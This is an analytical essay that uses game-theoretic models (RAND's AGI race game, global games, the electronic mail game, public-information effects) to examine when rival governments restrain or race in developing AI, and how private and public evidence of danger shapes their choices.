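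Hendrycks and Khoja also reject a close comparison with nuclear deterrence, for a different reason. They describe MAIM as preemption rather than retaliation. A state sabotages a project because it looks threatening, without waiting for an attack, so the state doesn't need to survive a first strike or let the victim know who was responsible. But because MAIM relies on acting early, it lacks one source of stability that nuclear deterrence has in the war model, where very large arsenals help because neither side gains by acting early.

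AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports fears that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon expects that countermeasures could defeat such efforts. But even unfounded fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis, because each acts partly on what it thinks the other believes.

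An AI race can also start gradually, and a government can slow down again after speeding up, whereas war in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model begins with one unmistakable act and ends all further choice. In their model, each period brings a new benefit of peace, unrelated to the last, which both sides learn once the period is over. Governments, however, may work for years without learning the true danger of AI, and the danger they face next year depends on what they build this year.

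Governments that can sabotage each other have at least three options, which are to restrain, race, or attack the rival's project. Sabotage may complement restraint, as Hendrycks and Khoja intend, or it may help a racer win. The calculations above include sabotage in the payoffs, but a full model would have to treat it as a separate action. If a government would rather give way than risk a war over sabotage, the contest would become a game of Chicken, in which each side does best by standing firm when the other backs down.

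## When does the single threshold disappear?

Eliminating dominated strategies produces a single threshold only if the elimination starts from both ends of the range of danger. If no danger is great enough to make a government restrain itself even if its rival races, elimination cannot start from the upper end, and racing can survive at any level of danger.

### If no evidence would make a government stop alone

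The game that Abraham and colleagues built for RAND lacks that range. Two countries each choose between restraint, a baseline speed of AGI development, and racing, an accelerated speed that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets B, the benefit of adopting its rival's technology. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. A country that restrains while its rival races has a smaller chance, x. If either country races, both lose c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

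Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. These numbers are invented, and they give the following expected payoffs.

| What the two countries do | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| Both restrain | 60 |
| It races, its rival restrains | 80 − c |
| It restrains, its rival races | 40 − c |
| Both race | 60 − c |

If its rival restrains, a country can raise its chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent by racing. That gain is worth 20, but racing also brings the cost c, so restraint is better when c is above 20. In general, the border is at c = (0.5 − x)(A − B). Below it the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria.

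If its rival races, a country loses c whether it races or restrains. Racing still gives it 20 more than restraint, so racing is the best reply however large c is. If c is 1,000, two racing countries get −940 each instead of 60, but one that restrained alone would get −960.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and view of the risks, and they suggest incomplete information as an extension. Suppose instead that each country has its own accurate but slightly noisy estimate of c. Racing is dominant below 20, so the elimination can start from the lower end. A country whose estimate is exactly at a shared cutoff, k, gives even odds that its rival will restrain. Its expected gain from restraint is ½(k − 20) − ½ × 20, which is zero at k = 40. The elimination therefore rules out restraint at every estimate below about 40. At c = 30, for example, both countries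 race and get 30 each, although with common knowledge of c they could both have restrained and got 60 each.

The elimination can't start from the upper end, because a country that expects its rival to race at every estimate does best to race at every estimate too. So the game has at least two equilibria: one where both countries always race, and one where each restrains when its own estimate is above about 40. Private noise can rule out restraint in this game, but it can never guarantee it. Peace isn't guaranteed in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of war either, since attacking in every period remains an equilibrium however valuable peace is.

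Worse test results alone therefore do not bring about restraint in RAND's game. Each country also needs a reason to expect restraint from the other. Abraham and colleagues, whose analysis does not include private signals, similarly argue that even when the incentives favour cooperation, the United States and China would need robust ways to share information and verify each other's commitments.

The gap arises because both countries incur the loss c whenever either one races, even if the careful country develops AGI first. If they incurred it only when a racing country won, a country that restrained against a racing rival would have a 25 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe by winning. Restraint would then be its best reply when c is above 80. The cutoff would still be 40, but restraint would be the only outcome above it.

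Ordinary profits could also give a country a reason to restrain alone. In a second version of RAND's game, play lasts for many rounds and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, each country earns a return every round that depends on both countries' speeds. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round and neither country changes its speed. A country with a racing rival then does better to restrain if careful development earns it at least 2.2 more per round than racing would. The cost c does not affect this comparison.

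### How much danger does a second racer add?

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might make a catastrophe more likely, which would change the game. In the restraint game, the second racer adds as much danger as the first. To cover the cases between no added danger and equal danger, suppose the second racer adds a fraction h of the first racer's danger, so that each government gets −(1 + h)θ if both race.

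Restraint is then better than racing by θ − g against a rival that restrains, and by hθ − l against one that races. If the rival is equally likely to do either, restraint and racing have the same expected payoff when θ = (g + l)/(1 + h). Restraint is dominant only when θ is above l/h. The table uses the usual payoffs, g = 4 and l = 10.

| Danger added by a second racer, as a fraction of the first (h) | Cutoff at even odds | Restraint is dominant above |
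|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 11.2 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 12.7 | 100 |
| 0 | 14 | no level |

As h falls to zero, the cutoff only doubles, but l/h, the level of danger at which a government would restrain alone, rises without limit. For any h above zero there is still a single threshold, provided both governments think the danger could exceed l/h. If h is 0.1, they have to think the danger could exceed 100, which is ten times the loss from being left behind.

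The danger may be capped too low for the single threshold to disappear. The restraint game adds the two governments' dangers together, which is nearly right when both are small. But if a catastrophe can happen only once, a second racer adds harm only if the first has not already caused it. Let K be the harm from the catastrophe and p the chance that each programme causes it, independently of the other. The first racer adds pK of expected harm and the second adds p(1 − p)K. The second amount is at most a quarter of K, when p is one half.

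A government that thinks being left behind is more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe would therefore never restrain if its rival was certain to race, whatever its own tests found. Extremely bad results would weaken its case for restraining alone, because if p is 0.95, the rival's programme will almost certainly cause the catastrophe anyway. With two governments like this, joint racing is an equilibrium at every level of danger.

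The missing range matters even more if governments differ in how much they mind the danger as well as in what they have measured. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, study two players who each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. Each knows its own hostility but not the other's. Suppose each might be hostile enough to play hawk whatever the other does, but neither could be mild enough to play dove regardless. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if hostility varies widely enough, both always play hawk in the only equilibrium.

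The restraint game can show how this happens. Suppose each government's θ reflects its own values, is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 10, and reveals nothing about its rival's θ. A quarter of governments are below 4 and race regardless. A government that knows this should race if its own θ is below 5.5. Its rival reasons the same way and so is at least 44 per cent likely to race, which makes racing the better choice below 6.6. The next step raises the cutoff to 7.5, and further steps raise it all the way to 10, so even a government with a θ of 9.9 ends up racing.

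Joint restraint at a danger of 6 could survive a fixed 30 per cent chance of reckless leaders because every other government was firmly willing to match a restrained rival. In this example only 25 per cent of governments are reckless, but others are almost reckless, and others are slightly less reckless than those, so each group has just enough reason to fear the slightly more reckless group before it.

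### When a rival's restraint is an invitation to race

So far, restraint by one government has made restraint more attractive to the other, but it can also make restraint less attractive. A government might think a lead in AI would be very valuable but that it could cheaply copy its rival if it fell behind. Suppose g is 10 and l is 4, the reverse of the usual values. Racing is still dominant below 4 and restraint above 10, but in between each government wants to do the opposite of its rival.

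At θ = 6, a government whose rival restrains gets 4 by racing and 0 by restraining. If the rival races, it gets −12 by racing and −10 by restraining. So there are three equilibria: two in which one government races and the other restrains, and one in which each races with probability 2/3. This is a game of Chicken, and the actions are strategic substitutes. When only one government races, it free-rides on its rival's restraint, which gives it the lead and keeps the total danger at 6 instead of 12.

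Chicken can also arise with the usual payoffs if a second racer adds much more danger than the first, so that one racer is tolerable but two are not. It occurs when the danger is between l/h and g, so with g = 4 and l = 10, h must exceed 2.5. Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken generally unrealistic in their model, where it would require the careful country to be more likely to develop AGI first.

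Accurate private estimates do not lead to a single outcome in Chicken. Suppose both governments plan to restrain if they estimate the danger to be above 7 and race if they estimate it to be below 7. A government that estimates 7.5 would want to break this rule and race, because it expects its rival to have also estimated more than 7 and to restrain. A government that estimates 6.5 would want to break it too, because it expects its rival to race and so prefers to restrain.

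An unequal equilibrium can survive in which one government races at any estimate below about 10 and the other restrains at any estimate above about 4. Swapping the roles gives another equilibrium. Carlsson and van Damme's general theorem doesn't help to choose between them, because it selects the risk-dominant equilibrium and the two are equally risky when the governments are identical.

Large errors can restore a single equilibrium. With normally distributed errors and these payoffs, the elimination leaves one cutoff, again 7, only if the standard deviation of the errors, σ, is above about 3.4, more than half the width of the range from 4 to 10. A government that sees 7.5 can then barely tell whether its rival saw more or less than 7, so its estimate is mainly evidence about the danger, and a higher danger favours restraint. But a single equilibrium doesn't make the governments' actions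 predictable. If the true danger is 7, each is equally likely to race or restrain, so there is only a one-in-four chance that both restrain.

Baliga and Sjöström prove a similar result for players whose hostility has a shared part and an individual part, with the individual part spread over a range of size ε. With uniform distributions, there is one equilibrium if ε is more than twice the width of the range in which the game is Chicken. There are several equilibria if ε is less than an eighth of that width and the players are sufficiently alike. In the stag hunt, either highly correlated information or large independent uncertainty can produce a single outcome, but in Chicken between similar players, highly correlated information leads to several equilibria.

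A known difference between the players can also leave a game of Chicken with only one equilibrium. This happens if both know that one is more hostile by more than 2ε, and either action could still turn out to be dominant for each of them. The less hostile player then acts dovishly unless hawkishness is dominant for it, and the more hostile player acts hawkishly unless dovishness is dominant for it. When their information is highly correlated, ε is small, so a small known difference is enough.

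A reputation for hostility therefore helps a player in Chicken, but in a stag hunt it can frighten the other side into aggression. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's examples, the player with the milder reputation acts aggressively at a lower level of hostility than its opponent does, because it has more reason to be afraid. If the United States and China disagree about whether they are in Chicken or a stag hunt, a show of determination that one side means as a deterrent could push the other to race.

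Free-riding can also undermine a pause with many members. Suppose ten AI powers need any eight of them to pause to prevent a catastrophe. If the pause holds, all ten gain 1, including those that stayed out, but each member loses 0.2 by joining. When everyone knows these numbers, any of the 45 possible groups of eight is an equilibrium, and so is no one joining. Now suppose each power has an accurate private estimate of the loss from joining, and all follow a rule of joining whenever that loss looks low enough. A power that sees a low loss expects the others to see one too, so it expects the pause to hold without it and does better by staying out. The rule is therefore not an equilibrium.

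### The same knowledge, with opposite results

Suppose again that each government is more inclined to show restraint if the other does, and that each action is dominant at some level of danger. The outcome still depends on what each government thinks the other might have believed, even about possibilities that both have ruled out.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives the classic example. Two players have to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. Their computers then exchange automatic confirmations until a message fails to arrive. Rubinstein shows that however many confirmations get through, the players' situation is very different from common knowledge.

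In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz use a version in which every message has a one-in-two chance of getting lost. On the scale of the restraint game, with g = 4 and l = 10, the danger in their example is equally likely to be 1.6, where racing is dominant, or 6.4, where both outcomes are possible. Only the first government observes the danger. If it is 6.4, the first government's computer sends a message, the second's replies, and so on.

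If the danger is 1.6, the first government races. If the second government receives nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that the danger is 1.6 and a one-third chance that it is 6.4 but the first message got lost. So the second government races too.

Suppose the first government has sent a message and received no reply. It knows that the danger is 6.4, but there is a two-thirds chance that its message never arrived, in which case its rival will race. Restraint at 6.4 requires 60 per cent confidence that the rival will restrain. The first government can be at most 33 per cent confident, so it races. The same reasoning applies after two messages or twenty. After twenty, both governments still race, even though each knows that the danger is 6.4, knows that the other knows it, and so on through many layers.

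If the danger level of 1.6 is replaced with 11.2, where restraint is dominant, and everything else stays the same, the first government restrains when the danger is 11.2 and the second restrains when it hears nothing. A first government that gets no reply sees at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will restrain, which is more than the 60 per cent it needs. It therefore restrains, and both governments restrain after any number of messages.

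After twenty messages, the two governments in each example agree about the danger and about what the other knows, through many layers of beliefs about beliefs. The governments in one example still act in the opposite way from those in the other, because the examples differ far down the chain of beliefs. A government that heard nothing would have suspected that AI was fairly safe in one example and extremely dangerous in the other.

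In 2007 Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this is a general problem. They call an action rationalizable if it survives the repeated elimination of actions that are never a best reply. In any situation with a finite number of possible beliefs, a suitable change in beliefs can make any chosen rationalizable action the only one that survives. The change can leave even the first thousand layers of beliefs almost exactly as they were. That action remains the only survivor after further small changes in beliefs.

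So a single outcome is common, but an analyst who knows only finitely many layers cannot be sure which one. In the middle range of the restraint game, both racing and restraint are rationalizable under common knowledge, so neither is a safe prediction unless the analyst assumes something about the remaining layers. The theorem requires each action to be dominant in some possible situation, so it doesn't cover RAND's original game, where restraint is never dominant. *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) gives conditions for a similar theorem when players move more than once.

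Whether the change in beliefs is small depends on how it is measured. In the second example, both governments originally thought there was a one-in-two chance that the danger was 11.2. Weinstein and Yildiz note that economists who compare situations by these original probabilities would consider this example far from a case where the danger is commonly known to be 6.4. By that standard, a small change can select racing, the risk-dominant action at 6.4, but not restraint.

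Whether restraint spreads also depends on the loss rate. *Rubinstein's Proof*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works through a version in which a message gets lost with probability ε. If ε is small, a missing reply is almost as likely to mean that the reply got lost as that the original message did, so restraint can no longer spread from 11.2 to 6.4. It can do so only if at least one message in three gets lost. Racing spreads from 1.6 at any loss rate.

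### Who is more alarmed?

In *Coordination and Incomplete Information*, a presidential address to the Econometric Society, Morris (2019) accepts that theorists must assume some common knowledge to predict anything. He proposes directly assuming common knowledge of even rank beliefs, meaning that each player gives even odds on who is more optimistic. Players then choose the risk-dominant action even if they do not observe a true value with random error. Morris suspects that the idea of such noisy observation has become a "stale metaphor".

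This helps to explain the two versions of the e-mail game. In both, a government thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival is one message behind it. Being behind means being less alarmed in the first version and more alarmed in the second. The prediction therefore depends on whether a government that has seen worrying evidence thinks its rival is more worried or less.

For the restraint game, let r be the probability that each government gives to its rival being less alarmed than it is. If r is the same at every estimate, the cutoff is

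g + (l − g)r, or 4 + 6r with the usual payoffs.

If each government thinks its rival is equally likely to be more or less alarmed than it is, the cutoff for restraint is a danger of 7. The cutoff rises to 8 if each puts r, the chance that its rival is less alarmed, at two thirds, and to 9.4 if each puts it at nine in ten. Two governments that each consider themselves the more responsible one could therefore both race at a danger of 7.5, although they would have restrained if each had considered itself typical. If each thought its rival was probably more alarmed, with r at one third, the cutoff would fall to 6.

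A player's belief about how its signal ranks against the others may also change with the signal. In a 2007 draft of their work on rank beliefs, Morris and colleagues show that there is still a single outcome if a higher signal never makes a player more confident of ranking above the others. Their example is a student with a high exam score who concludes that the exam was easy and that others probably did even better.

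The single threshold can disappear when a government with an unusually alarming result doubts its own test and concludes that its rival probably saw something milder. Then r rises with the estimate, and more than one cutoff can satisfy the formula. Evidence that both governments have already seen can have this effect, because each compares its own result with that evidence.

After a very large surprise, a player may again think it equally likely that others saw something bigger or smaller. Morris and Yildiz (2019), in *Crises*, assume that changes affecting everyone are occasionally enormous, while individual errors almost never are. A player who sees a moderate surprise may therefore attribute much of it to individual error. A player who sees an enormous one concludes that the world has changed, but can't tell how their own signal compares with others'. They show that, with a large number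 of players, only the risk-dominant action is then possible, whereas smaller surprises can leave both actions possible.

If the same holds for two governments, a sudden jump from 2 to 8 in their estimates of the danger would make both restrain, but they might go on racing if the estimates had risen to 8 over several years.

The even-odds belief also fails if the two governments can get the same reading, as they could on a rating with a few steps, such as "moderate" or "severe". Suppose there is a chance m that the rival has the same reading, and that otherwise its reading is equally likely to be higher or lower. A government with the lowest reading that calls for restraint then believes its rival will show restraint with probability (1 + m)/2. If the steps are small, any cutoff between about 7 − 3m and 7 + 3m can be an equilibrium. If m is one half, the range is about 5.5 to 8.5.

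Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) generalize this result in *Similarity of Information in Games*. They call information more similar if each player, given its own signal, thinks it more likely that others saw the same one. In a class of coordination games, greater similarity enlarges the set of equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy. In congestion games, where the actions are substitutes, it shrinks that set. Higher correlation between the signals does not guarantee these effects, because correlation can rise without making a player with a particular signal more confident that others saw the same one. Governments that rely on the same testing company might therefore find it easier to coordinate on restraint, but also easier to remain stuck in a race.

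Morris regards uniform rank beliefs as an assumption that researchers should test directly, in the laboratory or in the world, not as a rule for choosing an outcome in every coordination game.

### When governments choose what to measure

A government influences the signal of danger it receives by deciding which tests to pay for, and it may choose those tests with its rival in mind.

In *Coordination with flexible information acquisition*, Yang (2015) lets players choose what kind of information to acquire as well as how much. The cost is proportional to the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so players learn what matters most for their decision and may ignore the rest. When the cost is low, this freedom brings back several equilibria.

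In the restraint game, a government could pay for a test that shows only whether the danger is above 5. If the test is perfectly sharp and the rival government uses the same one, each knows what the other has learned, so they can coordinate on that threshold as if there were no error. Neither would gain from testing for a different level. They could equally settle on a threshold just above 4 and avoid most of the unnecessary racing, or get stuck with one near 10.

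Governments can't coordinate on such a line if their estimates contain random error, however small. They can with a sharp test, because they learn less about the danger but more about what the other will do. In *Flexible Information Acquisition in Strategic Situations*, the dissertation that contains an earlier version of this work, Yang (2012) adds that players can be strictly better off if they can discard information, which would never benefit someone deciding alone.

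Morris and Yang (2016), in *Coordination and Continuous Choice*, find that the number of equilibria depends on how hard it is to tell nearby levels of danger apart. If distinguishing 4.99 from 5.01 is sufficiently harder than distinguishing 4 from 6, players choose tests whose results change gradually with the danger, and there is one equilibrium. If players can use a test that switches sharply at a chosen level of danger, there are several. In a later version, *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, they show that when perfectly sharp tests are impossible and other information becomes easy to get, players act on the same even-odds belief as in an ordinary global game. They argue that this condition is realistic, so the standard results don't depend on signals being a true value plus an error.

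Letting players buy information doesn't remove the single threshold by itself. Liao and Szkup (2026), in *Coordination with sequential information acquisition*, study players who see a first private signal and can then pay for more. They find that when errors are normally distributed and players start with no leaning either way, the chance of ending up in the worse equilibrium does not depend on how precise, costly or available the extra information is. For AI, whether the threshold disappears depends largely on whether tests can separate models just below a danger line from those just above it. If a model on the line passes some runs and fails others, two governments that test it separately may get different answers, and each is again unsure what the other has seen.

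## What happens when evidence of danger becomes public or builds up?

A company may publish a worrying result, or an AI system may cause an accident that makes the news everywhere. Each government then has a public signal as well as the private one from its own tests. Both governments see the public signal, and each knows that the other sees it.

Morris and Shin work out how public information affects a global game. In the restraint game, let y be a public estimate of the danger, whose error has standard deviation τ (tau). The errors in the private signals, x, have standard deviation σ, as before. A view of the danger that both governments are known to have held before any tests would work the same way as y.

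### Why a public estimate moves the cutoff

Each government combines the two numbers into an overall estimate, giving more weight to the more accurate one:

(σ²y + τ²x)/(σ² + τ²).

If σ is 1 and τ is 2, the private signal gets four fifths of the weight and the public signal gets one fifth. If the public signal is then 5 and the private signal is 9, a government's overall estimate is 8.2.

This government also has to guess what its rival thinks. It expects the rival's private signal to be 8.2, the same as its own estimate of the danger. The rival will combine that signal with the same public signal of 5 and probably estimate the danger at about 7.6. So a government whose private evidence is more alarming than the public evidence expects its rival to be less alarmed than it is, and the even-odds belief no longer holds.

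When each government put a fixed probability r on its rival being less alarmed, the cutoff was 4 + 6r. Here r depends on how far the government's overall estimate is from the public one. The cutoff for the overall estimate, k, satisfies

k = 4 + 6Φ(√γ(k − y)/6),

where γ (gamma) measures how strongly the public estimate affects each government's guess about the other:

γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

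In the last formula, σ and τ are in units of l − g, which is 6 in the running example. An error of 1 therefore counts as 1/6, an error of 2 counts as 1/3, and γ is 1.25. The table shows the results for three public estimates.

| Public estimate | Cutoff for the overall estimate | Private signal needed to reach it | Chance that a government restrains if the true danger is 6 | Chance if the true danger is 8 |
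|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4 | 9.3 | under 0.1% | 10% |
| 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 16% | 84% |
| 9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 90% | over 99.9% |

In the first row, the public evidence is reassuring. A government at the cutoff has an overall danger estimate of 8.4, but it thinks there is a 74 per cent chance that its rival is less alarmed and will race. Even when the true danger is 8, each government has only a one-in-ten chance of restraining. In the last row, both governments will probably restrain when the danger is 6, a level at which two governments with accurate private estimates and no public evidence would race.

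### The publicity multiplier

In this example, the public estimate is much less informative about the danger than a private signal. If a government cared only about its own overall estimate, a one-point rise in the public estimate would offset a private signal a quarter of a point lower. But near the middle of the table, the same rise offsets a private signal about 1.26 points lower.

The effect on behaviour is therefore about five times as large as the information alone would justify. Morris and Shin call this ratio the publicity multiplier. When the public estimate rises, a government learns that AI is probably more dangerous. It also learns that its rival has heard the same thing, knows that the government has heard it, and is more likely to hold back.

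Financial markets often seem to overreact when a central bank announces something everyone already knew. Morris and Shin suggest that this may be rational, because traders learn what other traders have heard. They also describe Michael Chwe's test of this idea, which looked at advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final. Advertisers pay more per viewer for a very large audience if they sell things people want partly because others have them, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer, but not if they sell batteries. This is indirect evidence from consumers, and nobody has measured a publicity multiplier for governments.

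In the model, the multiplier is largest when the public and private evidence agree and the choice is close. It also grows as γ rises, until the model no longer has a single cutoff.

### When public evidence brings back several outcomes

As before, more than one cutoff can satisfy the equation for k if r, the chance a government gives to its rival being less alarmed, rises fast enough with its own estimate. Morris and Shin show that there is a single outcome for every possible public estimate if γ is at most 2π, or about 6.28. (The 2π comes from the height of the bell curve at its peak, which limits how quickly a government's guess about its rival can change.)

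With σ = 1 and τ = 2, γ is well below this limit. If the public error falls to 1, γ rises to 24. A public estimate of 7 then allows two stable cutoffs, at about 4.05 and 9.95, and an unstable one at 7. Each government gives its private signal half the weight, so any private signal between about 1 and 13 is compatible with either action. What a government does depends almost entirely on which cutoff it expects its rival to use.

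Several outcomes are possible only when the public estimate is between about 6.2 and 7.8. Outside that range only one outcome is possible, and the public estimate almost entirely determines it. If the estimate is 8, each government restrains unless its private signal is close to zero or below. If it is 6, each government races unless its private signal is about 14 or more.

The private evidence has to be very accurate to prevent this. When both errors are small, the private error must be less than about 0.6 times the square of the public error.

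| Error in the public estimate, τ | Largest private error, σ, that always leaves one outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.0059 |

Public alarm can therefore make joint restraint possible without guaranteeing it. Exact public evidence would make the danger common knowledge, which allows both outcomes whenever the danger is between 4 and 10. Slightly inaccurate public evidence still allows both over most of that range. For example, with a private error of 1 and a public error of 0.5, several outcomes are possible at any public estimate from about 4.7 to 9.3.

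Reassuring public evidence is more worrying, because it can keep both governments racing even after each has privately learned that the danger is greater. Suppose the public error is 1, the public estimate is 6 and both governments get private signals of 10, so each has an overall estimate of 8. They both race, because each thinks the other is probably relying on the reassuring public estimate. A government that wants restraint therefore has a reason to correct a mistaken public estimate, even if it is sure that its rival's experts don't believe that estimate.

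In *Speculative Attacks*, Heinemann and Illing (2000) find that when private signals have left only one possible outcome, an event that everyone sees but that carries no information about the economy does not make several possible again. Likewise, a popular film about rogue AI would not shift the threshold of 7 in the restraint game if both governments knew it was not evidence of danger. The film could matter if several outcomes were already possible, since it might lead both governments to expect the same one.

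### Public news that comes from private knowledge

So far, better private tests have protected the single outcome because the accuracy of the public evidence stayed fixed. In practice it may not stay fixed, because what governments and companies know privately affects their actions, and others can see some of those actions.

Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices* (2006), study this possibility in a financial crisis. People first trade an asset based on private information about the economy, then decide whether to attack a currency or withdraw money from a bank. The asset's price combines what all the traders know, but unpredictable changes in supply make it less accurate. When private signals are more accurate, traders rely on them more and the price becomes more informative. In the basic version of the model, halving the error in private signals cuts the error in the price to a quarter.

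When the public error shrinks this quickly, accurate enough private signals bring back several possible outcomes. This reverses the usual result, in which the public error is fixed and accurate enough private signals leave only one outcome. Angeletos and Werning get a similar result without a market by letting everyone see a rough public report of how many others are attacking. Even when only one outcome remains, better private information can make it depend more on random noise in the price.

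A simple version of the restraint game has the same property. Suppose leaks and published research always make the public estimate half as accurate as the private ones, so that τ = 2σ. Then γ is 1.25/σ². At a private error of 1 there is a single outcome, but once the private error falls below about 0.45, several become possible. At a private error of 0.25, there are several possible outcomes when the public estimate is between about 6.3 and 7.7. Improving governments' private tests therefore does not always make their choices more predictable.

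How far this applies to AI depends on how much of insiders' private information becomes public. Angeletos and Werning note that their result requires the error in the public signal to shrink fast enough as private signals improve, and that extra noise in the price can prevent this. Their model also involves a market rather than two governments. But the share prices of AI companies, the movement of researchers between laboratories and the construction of data centres might reveal some of what insiders believe.

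### Can public information do harm?

If public evidence affects behaviour so strongly, its errors matter more too. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social value of public information*, started a long debate among economists when they argued that more accurate public information can make people worse off overall.

In their model, each person wants to choose an action close to both the truth and what others choose. Matching others is a zero-sum contest, so society gains only when actions are close to the truth. People give public information more weight than is best for society because it helps them predict each other.

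Let a be the precision of the public signal (one divided by the square of its typical error), b the precision of private signals, and w the weight people put on matching others. The average squared distance from the truth is then

(a + b(1 − w)²)/(a + b(1 − w))².

Suppose w is three quarters and b is 1. With no public information, the average squared distance is 1. A public signal one eighth as precise as the private ones raises it to 1.33, which is worse than having no public signal. A public signal half as precise as the private ones brings it back to 1, and an equally precise one lowers it to 0.68. Making the public signal slightly more precise does harm only if its precision, a, is below b(1 − w)(2w − 1), which is never more than an eighth of b.

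Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model supports openness. In the model, more public information is good except in very special circumstances, and public information as precise as private information is always better than none. In a reply with the same main title, Morris, Shin and Tong call this an important contribution and treat the question as one of how large the effect is. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger when a central bank also acts directly on the economy.

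The dispute does not apply directly to the restraint game, where matching the rival has real value because joint restraint is better for both. In that game, the effect of public information depends on how dangerous AI actually is. We can return to the earlier example, with a private error of 1 and a public error of 2, and average over all possible public estimates.

| | Both restrain | Only one restrains | Both race | Average payoff to each |
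|---|---|---|---|---|
| True danger 6, private signals only | 3% | 27% | 71% | −10.9 |
| True danger 6, with a public estimate | 14% | 12% | 74% | −10.0 |
| True danger 8, private signals only | 71% | 27% | 3% | −3.3 |
| True danger 8, with a public estimate | 74% | 12% | 14% | −3.5 |

The public estimate makes the governments act alike more often. At a danger of 6 this helps, because a mistakenly high estimate sometimes makes both hold back. At a danger of 8 it does a little harm, because a mistakenly low estimate sometimes makes both race when each would have held back based on its private evidence. A more accurate public estimate would make the harmful mistakes at 8 rarer, but it would also remove the helpful ones at 6.

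### What past conduct reveals

Governments choose between restraint and racing again and again, and each choice can reveal what they believed when they made it.

Suppose two governments play the restraint game in two successive years. The danger and each government's private signal (σ = 1) stay the same, and there is no public estimate. Each sees what the other did in the first year. They choose one year at a time, without trying to influence what the other will infer. In the first year, each restrains if its signal is above 7.

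If both restrained, it is now common knowledge that both signals were above 7. A government that saw just over 7 raises its estimate of the danger to about 7.6. It also no longer has to worry that its rival saw 5, or that its rival thinks it saw 3. Such doubts no longer extend to the levels of danger at which racing is dominant, so both restrain again whatever their exact signals. If both raced, the same reasoning in reverse leads both to keep racing.

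If one government restrained and the other raced, both know that one signal was above 7 and the other below. Several outcomes are then possible again in the second year, even though a single cutoff governed the first. In one equilibrium both governments almost always restrain, and in another both almost always race. The governments may therefore have no clear prediction of what comes next.

Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) study a related kind of learning in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*. In each of many periods, many people can attack a regime, such as a currency peg. They do not see how many others attacked, but they know whether the regime survived. The first period has a single equilibrium outcome. If the regime survives, everyone knows that it is not among the weakest, so nobody will attack in later periods unless they expect enough others to. From then on, there is always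 an equilibrium in which nobody attacks.

New private information can make another attack possible. It weakens the effect of the earlier failure on people's beliefs, and if people initially thought the regime was strong, it also makes them rely less on that belief. But an attack need not come as soon as it is possible. Calm periods in which no attack can happen alternate, sometimes without any change in the regime's strength, with tense periods in which one may or may not happen. The regime's strength may determine whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attempts.

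The pause that needs enough members has the same payoffs as the attack on a regime. Joining takes the place of attacking, and the required share of members takes the place of the regime's strength. When joining costs 0.3, parties with no prior leaning form a pause if it requires less than about 70 per cent of them. If a first attempt fails, they all learn that the pause requires more than that share, and no amount of further private evidence will lead them to try again.

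If the players had begun with a shared and pessimistic view, the first attempt would have succeeded in fewer cases, and a later one could succeed as their own evidence improved. A second agreement on AI could then succeed after a first had failed. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan also consider a regime whose strength changes without anyone observing it directly. An old failure is then weaker evidence about the present, but their results still hold approximately if the changes are small. AI may change too much from year to year for those results to apply.

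### When one side misreads the other

All this assumes that governments see each other's past actions correctly. A government might slow its AI programme while its data centres stay busy with other work, and its rival might conclude that it is still racing.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) studies what such errors do over time. In its model, two sides take turns moving first. A normal side wants peace if the other does, but each suspects that the other may be a "bad" type that is always hostile. The second side sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one. The sides are unsure about each other's character and conduct, whereas in a global game they are unsure about a danger they share.

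Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side and mutual hostility 0. A side that acts peacefully towards a hostile one gets −1, and a side that is hostile to a peaceful one gets 0.5. Each side initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is bad, and one peaceful act in ten looks hostile. A normal side that moves first will act peacefully only if the chance of a peaceful reply is at least 50 per cent. The chance is 72 per cent, so it begins peacefully.

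If the other side misreads this first act, its suspicion rises from 20 to 71 per cent and it turns hostile. What happens next depends on whether the first side knows about the mistake.

If a side knows that the other has misread it, it understands that the hostility may come from a normal side. It does not become more suspicious, and it keeps acting peacefully until the other side sees one of its acts correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal sides are then certain to end up at peace.

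If it does not know, it sees only an unexplained hostile act. Its suspicion rises to 57 per cent, its chance of a peaceful reply falls to 39 per cent, and it turns hostile too. Each side now expects the other to be hostile whether it is normal or bad, so neither learns anything more, and both stay hostile for ever because of one mistake that neither can identify.

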